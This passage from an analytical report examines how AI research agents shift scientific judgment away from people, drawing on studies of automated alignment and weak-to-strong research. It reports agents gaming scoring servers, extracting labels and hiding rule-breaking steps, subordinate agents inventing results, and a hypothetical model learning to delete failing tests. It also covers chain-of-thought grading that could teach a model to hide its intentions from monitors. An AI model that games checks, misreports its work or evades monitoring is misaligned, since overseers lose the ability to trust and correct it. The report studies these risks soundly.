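The true share among all social scientists was probably lower, because Anthropic recruited people for a study that offered access to paid Claude accounts. Within the sample, the share was 39 percent among economists, 25 percent among political scientists and 4 percent among education researchers. Just over a quarter of doctoral students and postdocs used agents regularly, more than twice the rate among tenured professors. If the professor in charge of a project doesn't use agents and a student does, the professor may not know which parts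 of the analysis an agent chose.

The survey recorded kinds of use but not who made the decisions. Writing code to analyse data was the most common use, reported by 97 percent of coding agent users. This work can involve judgment, because someone has to choose which observations to exclude, how to treat missing values and which comparison to run. An economist who specifies all of these has delegated less judgment than one who asks an agent to see whether a policy worked, but both would give the same survey answer.

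Some evidence suggests that people outside research accept most of what AI gives them. In an Epoch AI survey, workers used 66 percent of AI outputs as produced or with only minor revisions, revised 27 percent more extensively, and mostly redid or heavily reworked 5 percent. Epoch warns that the amount of editing doesn't directly measure quality. It doesn't directly measure judgment either, since a person may read a good draft closely and find nothing to change.

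### What companies could record

Most of these measurements were designed to track productivity or the pace of automation, and they measure delegated judgment only indirectly. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) proposes fourteen metrics, several of which come closer to measuring who makes the decisions.

They start from what they call the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. By oversight they mean understanding the process and using that understanding to control it. Automation could narrow the gap if people use the time they save to check the work, or if AI tools help them check it. It could widen the gap if agents produce more work than people can review, or if researchers lose the detailed knowledge that comes from doing the research themselves.

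Chan and colleagues distinguish the capacity for oversight from the oversight that takes place. A company may have enough experts and good monitoring tools but still skip reviews to save time or money, in which case counting its reviewers would overstate its actual oversight.

The table lists the metrics they recommend companies use to track effects on oversight, with the effort they expect each to take. The last column applies each metric to judgment steps.

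| What the company records | Effort, according to Chan and colleagues | What it could show about judgment steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use of AI in high-stakes decisions | Among the most feasible to start with | Which major choices agents make or influence |
| How researchers spend their time | Among the most feasible to start with | Whether people use the time they save for checking and interpreting or for starting more experiments |
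| Lists of what AI systems have permission to do | Among the most feasible to start with | Which actions an agent can take without asking anyone |
| Incidents in which AI systems subvert the process | Somewhat more | How often agents get around human instructions or controls |
| Retrospective studies of how well oversight worked | The most | Which errors human reviewers missed |

The record of high-stakes decisions would do the most to capture what token counts miss. A company could log each decision to include a change in a core training run, noting who proposed it, what evidence the approver saw apart from the agent's summary, and whether the approver changed the recommendation. The log would include even a one-line recommendation, which adds almost nothing to a token count. Someone would still have to define "high-stakes", and a company that defined it narrowly could leave out the early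 choices that made the final one almost inevitable.

Chan and colleagues recommend reading the metrics together because each is misleading alone. More use of AI in high-stakes decisions might be harmless if the AI's recommendations were good. But if more defects were also found in AI-produced work, they say, the combination could raise significant concerns.

Companies have begun to publish some related figures. Anthropic reported that in one week of July 2026, safety work received about 6 percent of the computing power the company used for AI research and development, and about 12 percent of the portion used for AI-driven research. These figures resemble another proposed metric, the distribution of compute. OpenAI's September figures on running time and interventions partly cover the extent of automation, but don't include a count of high-stakes decisions.

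A detailed record of such decisions could reveal a company's research plans. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that companies share some metrics only with auditors or key government officials, and that governments set up confidential reporting and possibly publish only industry-wide totals. Totals would protect commercial secrets, but they could also hide that one company had handed over far more decisions than the others.

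## Choosing the research problem

Choosing a research problem means deciding on the question, the measure of success, the budget, and what to leave unstudied. The researcher in the long-task example has chosen her question when she decides to work on long programming tasks, but she still needs a measure. If she picks the share of tasks whose tests pass, the agents will work towards passing tests. The project will then not study whether a person could maintain the resulting programs, even though nobody decided to leave that out.

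A budget can also exclude research without anyone noticing. In Anthropic's April 2026 project on weak models supervising strong ones, the researchers used small models so that each training run would take less than two hours. They later noted that methods involving reinforcement learning mostly failed on models that small but might work on more capable ones. Choosing small models for speed therefore partly determined which methods could succeed.

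These choices take little time compared with the work that follows from them. Anthropic estimates that setting direction makes up a single-digit percentage of the work of building AI, and reasons that if people spend most of their time on it, each person will direct far more work than before. The agents are unlikely to correct a badly chosen goal. In a simple automated research loop, an agent changes some code, trains a model briefly and keeps the change if the score improves. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) argues that the agent cannot learn from the score which direction deserves attention, and that loops without outside direction tend to end up making small refinements to whatever already works best.

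A goal specifies an outcome, but there may be many ways to reach it, including some that the person who set the goal never imagined and would have ruled out.

### The weak-to-strong project

The April project concerned a problem that people may face themselves, which is how to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a small language model in place of the human supervisor. The small model labels training examples, making some mistakes, and a larger model learns from the labels. The larger model may copy its teacher's mistakes, or it may draw on what it already knows and do better than its teacher. The measure of success is the "performance gap recovered":

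performance gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the score the student reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60 percent, the ceiling is 80 percent and the student scores 75 percent, the student has recovered 0.75 of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling.

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best result was 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days. Each had an isolated workspace, a forum for sharing findings, and access to a server that scored its predictions. After 800 cumulative hours, the agents had reached 0.97. Their work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

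The comparison probably makes the agents look better than they are. The human figure came from tuning existing methods, not from an open-ended search of the same length. The agents could also submit predictions to the scoring server as often as they liked, so some of their gain may come from fitting that set of test questions.

The methods worked less reliably on other tasks. Anthropic's summary of the project, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reports that the agents' best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on a task that involved checking mathematical answers and 0.47 on one that involved checking computer programs. Their second-best method recovered 0.75 in mathematics but worsened performance on programs.

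Wen and colleagues also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, which was within ordinary variation. They suspect that the gain was small partly because they used a simple way of reading the model's preferences. Anthropic's summary describes the method they tried as the agents' most effective, but the researchers identify it as one that had recovered 0.78 of the gap, so the best method may never have been tried in production. They also conclude that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents used to find them.

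### How much control the researchers had

The researchers used the problem and the rubric to control what the agents tried to improve, but they had much less control over how the agents did it. On the mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually right, so it told the strong model to pick that answer and ignored the teacher. On the programming task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Agents also extracted correct labels from the scoring server by changing their prediction for one example, resubmitting, and checking whether the score rose.

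None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the researchers patched the environment. Capping submissions suppressed the tricks only when the cap was very severe, such as ten submissions in hundreds of hours. Anthropic detected and disqualified the entries, and recommends that people inspect the results and methods of automated researchers.

A researcher who chose the problem and wrote the rubric, but then watched only the score, would have mistaken the tricks for progress toward the goal. On the programming task, she might have concluded that a weak model can supervise a strong one, when the agents had bypassed both models. The researchers avoided this mistake by later deciding which entries to reject and where else to test the methods.

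Besides the problem and the rubric, the researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting suggestion, such as using tools that examine a model's internal workings or giving some training examples more weight than others. Without these suggestions, the agents soon settled on a few similar approaches and made much less progress, although they still nearly tripled the human result. In early trials with more detailed guidance, agents did worse when they had to follow a fixed workflow, and much worse when they had to work from a list of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance. The researchers' vague suggestions improved the search, but the agents also succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail.

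A more demanding measure can give the person who chooses it more control. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) picked ten kinds of unwanted behaviour, such as deception, and several benchmarks (standard tests) for each. Agents then devised training methods to reduce the behaviour. The score was a geometric mean across three to five benchmarks, so a method scored zero if it failed to improve on even one of them. The researchers kept a further benchmark hidden from the agents for checking. Before each training run, the agent had to describe its method in a short paper, and AI monitors compared the paper with the code.

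For all ten behaviours, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. When agents optimised a single benchmark instead, the gains did not generalise. Chen and colleagues still excluded 2.4 percent of 1,601 runs for cheating, including some in which an agent hid a step that broke the rules. Starting the agents from experienced researchers' ideas did not improve their results, so the most important human contribution to this project was probably choosing the behaviours and benchmarks, which was harder than naming a topic. Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck in this kind of safety research to move from producing and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can't exploit.

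### The pull towards measurable problems

Anthropic chose the weak-to-strong problem partly because it has a single, objective measure of success. That was reasonable for a first experiment, but the need for a score had shortened the list of candidates before anyone chose among them.

*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI exerts this pull throughout the natural sciences. The paper links it to the McNamara fallacy, in which an institution measures what is easy to measure, disregards the rest, and eventually acts as if the rest did not exist. AI methods need a numerical signal to optimise and often a lot of conveniently formatted data. Researchers who start with a powerful tool and then look for a use for it will therefore tend to pass over important problems that lack either.

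The main example is the search for solid materials to carry charge inside batteries. An AI system can propose materials with whatever property a scientist specifies, and ionic conductivity is easy to specify. But a usable battery material must also be stable where it touches other components and practical to manufacture, and someone has to judge which of these requirements is holding the field back. If the scientist picks conductivity because the system handles it well, the tool has influenced the scientist's choice.

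Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) provide the largest body of evidence in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*. They examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences and used a language model to identify about 311,000 that relied on AI methods. They then mapped the papers so that those on similar subjects lay close together, and compared how much of the map equal-sized samples of AI and non-AI papers covered. The AI papers covered 4.63 percent less. Papers that built on the same AI paper were also 22 percent less likely to engage with one another than papers that built on the same non-AI paper. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations, so they had strong personal reasons to keep using it.

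Hao and colleagues found that the availability of data was a major factor in the narrowing, while a topic's funding priority and original impact had almost no relation to it. They acknowledge that they can't fully establish that AI caused the effects. Their study also covers human scientists who mostly used older kinds of machine learning, and it leaves out computer science, so it offers only indirect evidence about agents that do AI research.

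Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, gave research agents sets of five related papers and collected 219,655 ideas in 12 fields. The ideas were 7.5 percent less spread out than human papers in the same areas, even though the instructions asked for novelty. Mathematics was the only field without this pattern. The ideas also stayed closer to the starting papers than later human work did. Most of the models were small, but the strongest one, GPT-5.4, showed a larger gap than the others, so model weakness probably doesn't fully explain the result. Consulting several models doesn't help much either. When Bisht and colleagues asked for ways to extend papers on materials science, ten suggestions from one model amounted to about 2.9 distinct ideas, and ten suggestions from ten different models amounted to only 3.6.

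Results from studies of whole fields are less consistent. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) also found that AI-based work clusters. In most fields, the five most common topics made up a share about 20 percentage points larger than in other work. But *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) found no change in the diversity of topics in physics and mathematics after 2022. An apparent decline in the health and life sciences largely disappeared once the analysis removed stock phrases. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026) found that scientists explored more widely after language models spread.

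These findings can all be true. AI papers made up only 0.75 percent of those Hao and colleagues examined, so they could cluster tightly without making science as a whole much narrower. A company whose agents do most of its research would have less human-led work to offset the clustering.

At an AI company, a preference for measurable problems could lead researchers to work on making models more capable rather than making them safe. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) distinguishes crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree on the right answer, from fuzzy ones, where reasonable experts may disagree. It argues that fuzzy tasks are especially common in alignment research, because researchers cannot observe in advance whether a model will misbehave in use. They have to infer this from substitutes such as behavioural tests.

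Wen and colleagues hope for the opposite effect, with agents taking over well-specified problems so that researchers can work on vaguer, riskier ones. That could happen, but only if companies give those researchers the time and computing power that agents could otherwise use to raise a score.

### Agents that choose their own questions

Bisht and colleagues point out that people specified the problem in AI's best-known scientific successes. In an October 2026 experiment, reported in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) tested how little people need to specify. Fujimura set a broad area in one or two sentences (societal problems that researchers can study with open data), and an agent then chose a question, carried out the study on a laptop and wrote a paper.

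The agent followed a written procedure. It listed recent technologies, looked for fields in which each might remove an obstacle, and wrote at least twelve candidate questions beyond its first three ideas. It then checked the candidates for six kinds of flaw, such as an answer that followed from the definitions or a lack of public data to verify it. It scored the candidates for novelty, impact and other qualities, sent the best five to a second model for criticism, and then chose one. A third model reran the finished study and reviewed the draft.

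All five reported runs produced a revised paper without any research advice from a person. The agents wrote 77 candidate questions in total and took between 33 and 72 minutes to settle on one. One study asked whether satellite data could detect a year's change in US tree cover, and two others were about mapping wetlands. The critic never changed which question an agent chose, but in every run it changed how the agent compared or measured things. Two other AI models reviewed the final papers and rated correctness at 4.4 and 3.8 out of 5, but novelty at only 3.0 and 2.2. In 19 of their 20 reviews, they judged that a reader could have guessed part of the main answer from the study's design.

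The experiment shows that an agent can choose a specific question and pursue it to a finished paper. It also fits the claim that AI favours data-rich problems, since four of the five studies used the same kind of satellite data. But the procedure required agents to revise or discard any question that involved AI judgments they could not check against public data. A person had written this preference for measurable problems into the rules, and Fujimura attributes the clustering around satellite data partly to the procedure. It is not known what the agents would have chosen without that rule.

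The 13 development runs are more informative about the human choice. When the instructions named computer science as the field, the agents mostly chose technical subjects such as data caches and document retrieval. Fujimura then removed the field and added a sentence suggesting societal problems, and 14 of the next 15 candidates concerned such problems. Other instructions changed at the same time, so the sentence may not account for the whole shift. The evaluation covers only five runs with one research model, and no human has yet assessed the papers. Fujimura also decided to count the first run after seeing three later results, a change the paper discloses.

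Even with these limits, the experiment suggests that a person can change almost the whole research agenda with one sentence and still know very little about the research that will follow. The person who wrote the sentence would have known that the agents were studying a societal problem, but not that two of them would pick wetlands. She also would not have known that one of the wetland drafts claimed a benefit from satellite data when scrambled data had produced changes just as large. The reviewing model caught that error.

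### Whether choosing the problem is enough

Choosing the problem lets people decide where research starts, but does not by itself keep them informed. How long their control lasts depends on how narrow the goal is and how much the agents do before someone chooses again. A narrow goal with several measures of success that are hard to exploit can constrain weeks of work, while agents given a broad goal may settle the important questions within an hour.

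Choosing more often helps only if the person learns something between choices. If she sees only a score and the agents' account of it, she will choose the next problem using information the agents selected. She still has real authority, since she can redirect the research or refuse to fund it. But she can't tell whether the last project succeeded, so she has no sound basis for deciding whether to continue it. To stay in charge after the first round, she also needs a say in how the results are interpreted.

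## Interpreting the results

Interpreting a result means deciding what an experiment found and what to do about it. When the copy of the model that trained on longer tasks scores higher, the researcher in the long-task example has four things to judge:

- whether the experiment measured what she intended
- whether the effect is real
- what explains it
- what to do in the next experiment

A researcher can misread a higher score by being wrong about what the evaluation measures, whether the difference is due to chance, or what caused it. If a model can finish the evaluation's long tasks by treating them as several short ones, a higher score is weak evidence that it keeps track of long work. Even if the evaluation is sound and the difference is real, the longer training tasks may have taught the model to track its progress, or they may just have contained more varied code. Which explanation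 the researcher accepts determines whether they make the tasks longer still or collect different code.

Agents can run an experiment well without interpreting its results. *Atria Dawn* (2026), a report on the development of a language model of that name, draws on agent logs and 769 task records from 56 participants. Agents often proposed methods and carried out revisions, but people made most of the final decisions. The report argues that to decide what to investigate next, someone has to judge whether a result is a reason to refine the approach, question an assumption or try something else. The participants were describing their own role, so they may have overstated it.

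### Why this step keeps people informed

The person who interprets the results compares what she expected with what happened, and an unexpected problem is most likely to show up in that comparison. Someone who chooses a problem knows what the research is about, and someone who approves a change knows what another person or an agent concluded, but neither makes this comparison.

In *The End of Consensus Research?*, Burgelin, Guerraoui and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent twenty rounds to speed up a consensus protocol. Such a protocol lets computers holding copies of the same data agree on the order of commands even if some of them fail. Delays fell in the first two rounds and then barely changed. The best version had an average delay of about 180 milliseconds, compared with 196 for a leading existing protocol.

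When the researchers read the agent's record themselves, they found that the early gains came mainly from well-known optimisations. They also noticed that versions from rounds 3 to 14 had defects that could make the system unavailable even when most of the computers were still working, a failure that this kind of protocol is supposed to prevent.

The diagnosis shaped the next experiment, in which Burgelin and colleagues gave the agent an organised library of known techniques, reusable code for the routine parts, and tools for proving a design safe. The agent then produced a protocol with 12.2 percent less average delay than the fastest alternative when half the commands were writes. They caution that the two set-ups are not a controlled comparison, so the diagnosis may not account for all the improvement.

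A person who reads only the agent's own summary does much less of this work. The summary already contains an answer to each of the four questions, and she can check whether the conclusion follows from the facts given but not whether important facts are missing. Even an honest agent has to leave out nearly everything it did, including whatever it considers irrelevant. If it misjudges what is relevant, it has probably left out the evidence of its mistake. The agent that used one fruit fly to represent all the others could have reported a plausible average speed. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of checking it oneself, makes the reader less likely to look for missing facts.

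### A gain of three points

Suppose a model's score on a benchmark of 500 programming tasks rises from 61 to 64 percent after a change to its training. The change may have improved the model, some of the test tasks may have leaked into the training data, or someone may have altered the grader between the two measurements.

Luck could also explain the gain, and the researcher can estimate how likely that is by looking at which tasks changed. If the new model solves 40 tasks that the old one failed and fails 25 that the old one solved, 65 results changed. If each was equally likely to go either way, chance would typically produce a net difference of about 8 tasks, the square root of 65. The net gain of 15 is then suggestive but not conclusive. If the new model instead gains 16 tasks and loses one, the net gain is still 15, but the typical chance difference is about 4, so luck is a poor explanation.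 This calculation doesn't cover variation between training runs, so she also needs to repeat the training.

The table shows how she could tell the other explanations apart.

| Possible cause | What she inspects | What she would find | What she does next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Better method | Both models' scores on newly written tasks, and repeated training runs | The gain persists, mainly on the kind of task she expected to improve | Tests the change on a larger model |
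| Leaked test data | The training data, including reworded copies of the test tasks | Many of the newly solved tasks are in the training data, and the gain disappears on new tasks | Removes the copies and trains again |
| Change in grading | The grader's revision history, and both models' saved answers marked by the same version of the grader | The old model also scores about 64 percent with the new grader | Marks earlier results again and rechecks conclusions that relied on them |

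The causes can also combine, each contributing about a point. A change in grading isn't necessarily a mistake. If the old grader wrongly rejected correct answers, 64 percent is the more accurate score for both models, and the training change didn't improve it.

An agent could accurately report "a three-point gain after training on longer tasks" in all of these cases. To tell them apart, the researcher needs the individual tasks and answers, the grader's code and the training data. An agent can search and regrade for her, but she has to know that those checks are necessary and have access to the material behind them. A company that accepts changes by score alone would treat all of these cases the same.

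### Why the original authors rejected the agents' papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could do such research without a person. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate computing power for experiments to answer each question and write a paper. The researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

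The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People fixed a bug in the software that ran the agents, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable draft. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The paper that scored 2 was about whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its parameters. The agent trained models on text typical of a trait, such as cheerfulness, and measured the trait mainly by counting words from a list associated with it. The reviewer called this measure weak and potentially circular, since a model that has only picked up cheerful vocabulary would score well. He also objected that the agent had hand-picked its five main traits and used small training sets with little justification.

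The other paper was about models that make predictions from tables of data. The agent had to design an alarm for when new data made such a model less accurate, and the alarm had to exploit something particular to this type of model. The agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none helped, and concluded that no internal signal would. The reviewer agreed from his own experience that the signals it tried don't work, but called the general conclusion "a huge leap". The agent also proposed an alarm that ignored the model's internals, which the reviewer considered largely a repeat of published methods. This alarm scored 0.76 on artificial changes in the data but only 0.60 on real ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

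Most of these are failures of interpretation. In the personality project, the agent didn't establish that it was measuring the right thing. In the other project, it concluded too much from a negative result and then chose its next steps badly. It ruled out six approaches within fourteen hours and never changed direction again, although more than 100 hours remained. One reviewer said the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

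Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a stronger conclusion. In five cases a subordinate agent invented or misreported a result, and the agent in charge caught it each time. AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but they listed the fatal flaws alongside minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments.

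Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that agents had written the papers, and the reviewers had already answered the questions in their own way, which may have made them harsher. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that several of the project's leaders are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. A rerun of the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems, though it used real data more extensively. Neither the original test nor the rerun included the strongest models. The study is therefore better evidence about what went wrong in mid-2026 than about how long those problems will last.

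The reviewers had spent months on the same questions, so they knew which measures to distrust and which methods already existed. A manager who received the same papers as part of a large batch would have found them much harder to judge.

### Where reviewers miss errors

Experts could easily see the faults in those two papers. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving, is about research in which experts would approve a wrong answer. It calls a fuzzy task hard to supervise when human judgment about it is systematically flawed. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, people reliably recognise a bus in a picture, even though nobody can specify exactly what makes a picture show one.

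Bowkis and colleagues argue that hard-to-supervise tasks are especially dangerous to automate. Developers train agents partly on human approval. This training discourages errors that reviewers can spot, but it may reward errors they miss as much as correct answers. The remaining errors are therefore concentrated among those that people are least likely to catch. Agents may also make mistakes that no human colleague would make, so reviewers don't think to look for them. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model under test that someone is checking whether it secretly pursues its own goals.

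Interpretation becomes even harder when people combine many results. Suppose ten studies suggest that a new model is safe, and each has a 20 percent chance of being misleading. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is about one in ten million. But if they all rest on one assumption that has a 20 percent chance of being false, the chance that all ten are misleading is 20 percent. Studies by copies of the same agent are likely to share assumptions, and a reviewer may find nothing wrong with any single study.

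This argument is specifically about alignment research. In most fields, later experiments or practical failures eventually expose a mistake, but a mistaken conclusion that a powerful model is safe might be discovered only after the company has released the model. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that human research contains undetected errors too, and that many errors in current models' work are still fairly easy to catch. Nobody has measured how quickly that is changing. Chen and colleagues, whose agents reduced ten kinds of unwanted behaviour, warn that their results may not apply to research that is hard to supervise.

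Keeping a person in the interpretation step doesn't solve this problem, because she could have time, raw data and real authority and still be persuaded by a bad argument.

### Illusions of understanding

People can also be wrong about how well they understand a result. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, describe three such illusions:

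- **Explanatory depth:** scientists believe they understand a phenomenon more deeply than they do.
- **Exploratory breadth:** they believe they are considering every hypothesis they could test, when they are considering only those that suit AI tools.
- **Objectivity:** they believe an AI tool has no point of view or represents all points of view, when it reflects its training data and its developers.

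The illusion of depth is most relevant to interpretation. Messeri and Crockett cite an experiment in which people who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon reported, without any basis, that they understood it better themselves. In other research, students who answered test questions with AI help overestimated their own knowledge. Scientists make a related mistake when they treat a model that predicts something accurately as an explanation of it. For example, if an agent can predict which training mixtures will score well, the researcher may feel she knows why.

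*The Industrialization of Research* (2026) compares this with chess, where the best programs beat every human player but their calculations don't correspond to human ideas about the game. It argues that scientists need theories they can follow, partly so that they can find errors and know when a theory stops working. In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) distinguish between understanding a claim, being able to challenge it, and keeping the skills to work without a particular AI system. They expect that people will often keep the first ability but that heavy reliance on AI will erode the other two. A researcher might explain an agent's finding fluently but be unable to say what evidence would refute it.

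Messeri and Crockett consider the risk low for some uses, such as having AI write code the scientist could have written herself. Their paper is a conceptual argument that draws on psychology experiments, not a study of AI researchers, and it predates agents that can run whole projects. They expect the risks to persist, and perhaps grow, as the tools become more convincing.

*Making Automation Work for Social Scientists* (Crockett, 2026) traces the risks to one source, the outsourcing of scientific judgment to automated systems and the companies that control them. The essay recommends tools for specific tasks, open-source models with clear documentation, and continued support for research that can't be reduced to numbers. Crockett is writing about social scientists, who can't inspect the commercial models they use. Researchers at an AI company may know much more about their model, but they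 work for a business with a stake in their conclusions.

### How AI analysis can widen understanding

AI-written analysis can also help people understand things they would otherwise have missed. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of anecdotes, includes AI-generated designs for quantum optics experiments that at first seemed impossible. It concludes that experts are still needed to tell a breakthrough from a trick that exploits a flaw in the set-up. Burgelin and colleagues' agents, working with proof-checking software, found four previously unreported safety flaws in existing protocols.

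Some records are also too large for people to read without AI. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three people spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying an incident involving multiple agents. The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, far too many for the three to read closely in that time on their own.

Whether such help improves people's understanding probably depends on how they use it. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) cites one study in which people performed worse on their own after unrestricted AI assistance, and another in which a structured AI tutor helped people learn. It concludes that neither result settles whether AI generally improves or harms understanding. It also doesn't assume that people understood an explanation just because they received one.

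To understand the three-point gain, the researcher could have an agent list every task whose result changed and group the tasks by likely cause. She could then read a random sample of the answers herself, including a few that the agent had called uninteresting. She could also write down what she expects before the next run. If her predictions keep failing, she doesn't yet understand the result, however clear the agent's explanation seemed.

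## Deciding what goes into the next model

In the long-task example, the researcher's conclusion that longer tasks help changes the company's main models only when someone adds those tasks to a core training run. Choosing to add them is a lineage decision, a decision to use a result, method or dataset in building a successor model. A model's lineage is the models, data, code and methods behind it, and the successors that developers build from it.

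A flaw that enters a model can affect every project that uses the model, including the work of building and testing its replacement. Mistakes elsewhere in research often stay within one project. A badly chosen problem wastes time and computing power, and a later experiment may correct a wrong interpretation.

### Six lineage decisions

Developers decide which code to merge into their shared software, which data and AI-generated feedback to train on, which training methods to adopt, which large training runs to start, which checkpoints (copies of a model's parameters saved partway through training) to use, and which models to release. Companies publish little about who makes the smaller decisions, so the table describes common practice in machine learning rather than any one company's rules.

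| Decision | Who usually decides | Evidence | How easily people can reverse it | What a successor inherits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Merging code | An engineer, sometimes only an automatic check | Tests and a review of the change | Easily, until a training run has used the code | Software for training, grading and monitoring |
| Admitting data or AI-generated feedback | The team preparing the data | Samples, filters and small training runs | Easily before training, but afterwards often only by retraining | Facts, habits and standards in the data |
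| Adopting a training method | The team planning the core run | Comparisons on smaller models | Easily before the run, at great cost afterwards | The behaviour the method rewards, and often the method itself |
| Committing a large run | Research leaders | Smaller runs, forecasts and safety tests | They can stop the run but can't recover the computing power | Every change that the run combines |
| Choosing a checkpoint | The team in charge of the run | Scores and observed behaviour | Easily, while the other checkpoints exist | The parameters, with any flaws in them |
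| Releasing a model | Company leaders, often with a safety committee's advice | Evaluations and trial use | They can withdraw access but can't undo the effects | Data from its use, and any work it does on the successor |

An engineer can remove a faulty grader from the shared code in a minute, but that doesn't undo what a model has already learned from training on its scores.

With AI-generated feedback, one model scores or compares another's answers, and the training software treats those judgments as correct. A person may read a few hundred judgments before approving a million for training. The next model then learns the judging model's preferences, including any that didn't show up in the sample.

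Choosing a checkpoint can determine how a model behaves, even when the choice seems purely technical. Suppose a later checkpoint completes more tasks than an earlier one but acts without permission more often. Someone who picks the later one for its higher score also accepts more unauthorised work, perhaps without realising it.

Companies' most formal procedures are for release decisions. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, lists a Safety Advisory Group at OpenAI that reports to the company's leaders and a board committee. Under Anthropic's plan, high-risk cases go to the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, while internal safety councils handle review at Google DeepMind.

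These procedures mostly concern the public, but a model starts to influence its successor when the company's own staff and agents begin using it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers externally deployed models, and internal ones only in some cases. For its Astra models, OpenAI has added a mandatory alignment evaluation before wider internal use.

### How a successor inherits a flaw

Suppose the grader for the long tasks accepts any program that passes its tests, even if the model deleted the tests that failed. A model trained with this grader learns to delete tests. The company then uses that model to write graders for the next model, label training data and review other agents' code. The model may write graders with the same gap and approve code that relies on them.

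By that time the company may have retired the original grader, so correcting it would make no difference. People looking for the flaw would also rely partly on tools the flawed model wrote. A successor trained from scratch on other data could still avoid the flaw, and a test written by a person or an unrelated model could expose it. But someone has to arrange for such training or testing, and nobody has an obvious reason to if all the existing tests pass.

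According to a second-hand account, *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in May that it had accidentally graded some models' chains of thought during reinforcement learning. A chain of thought is the text in which a model reasons before it acts, and developers monitor it for signs of bad intentions. Grading this text could teach a model to write reasoning that looks innocent.

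The affected models included versions from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, all already released, so the mistake got past several release decisions. OpenAI reportedly found no clear sign that monitoring had become less reliable. The account doesn't establish whether later models inherited anything from earlier ones or went through the same faulty process.

Some flaws appear only when people use a model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving some staff access to a model trained for long-running tasks. They saw failures that the company's existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from those failures and added monitoring before restoring limited access. If OpenAI had put the model straight to work on its successor, those failures could have affected the new model's code before anyone had a test for them.

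### Acceptance by score

In a simple research loop, an agent keeps any change that improves a score, and no person has to approve it. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote one called autoresearch. Each experiment builds on the changes kept so far, trains a small language model for exactly five minutes, and scores how well the model predicts text it hasn't seen. *karpathy/autoresearch* gives a pace of about 12 experiments an hour, or roughly 100 overnight.

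Karpathy had spent months tuning a training setup by hand, and in one night an agent found adjustments he had overlooked. In The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research*, he concludes that researchers should take themselves out of the loop where objective measures exist. He expects weaker results in areas that are harder to measure. *The AutoResearch Moment*, by He, Zhou and colleagues, describes the human role as moving from experimenter to research director.

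Even with a good measure, a loop like this can keep changes that don't help, because identical code can score differently from one run to the next. Suppose an agent tries 100 changes that have no effect, and the loop keeps any change that beats the best score so far. The first change has a 1 in 2 chance of beating the original, the second has a 1 in 3 chance of being the best of three, and so on. On average, the loop would keep 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/101, or about 4.2, of these changes and report them as improvements.

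Prolific's *When does autoresearch need a human?* (2026) describes a similar case. Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies, had an agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 improve the training of a small chatbot. The chatbot learned from pairs of answers, with one in each pair labelled as better. The score was the share of unseen pairs in which training had moved the chatbot towards the better answer, so an untrained chatbot scores 0.5 by definition.

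The agent planned 50 experiments, of which 45 ran. Its best score was 0.508, which it couldn't reproduce. Because the loop tested each change with a single run, it kept the change that produced this score and built on it. The agent's final version scored 0.492, slightly worse than no training.

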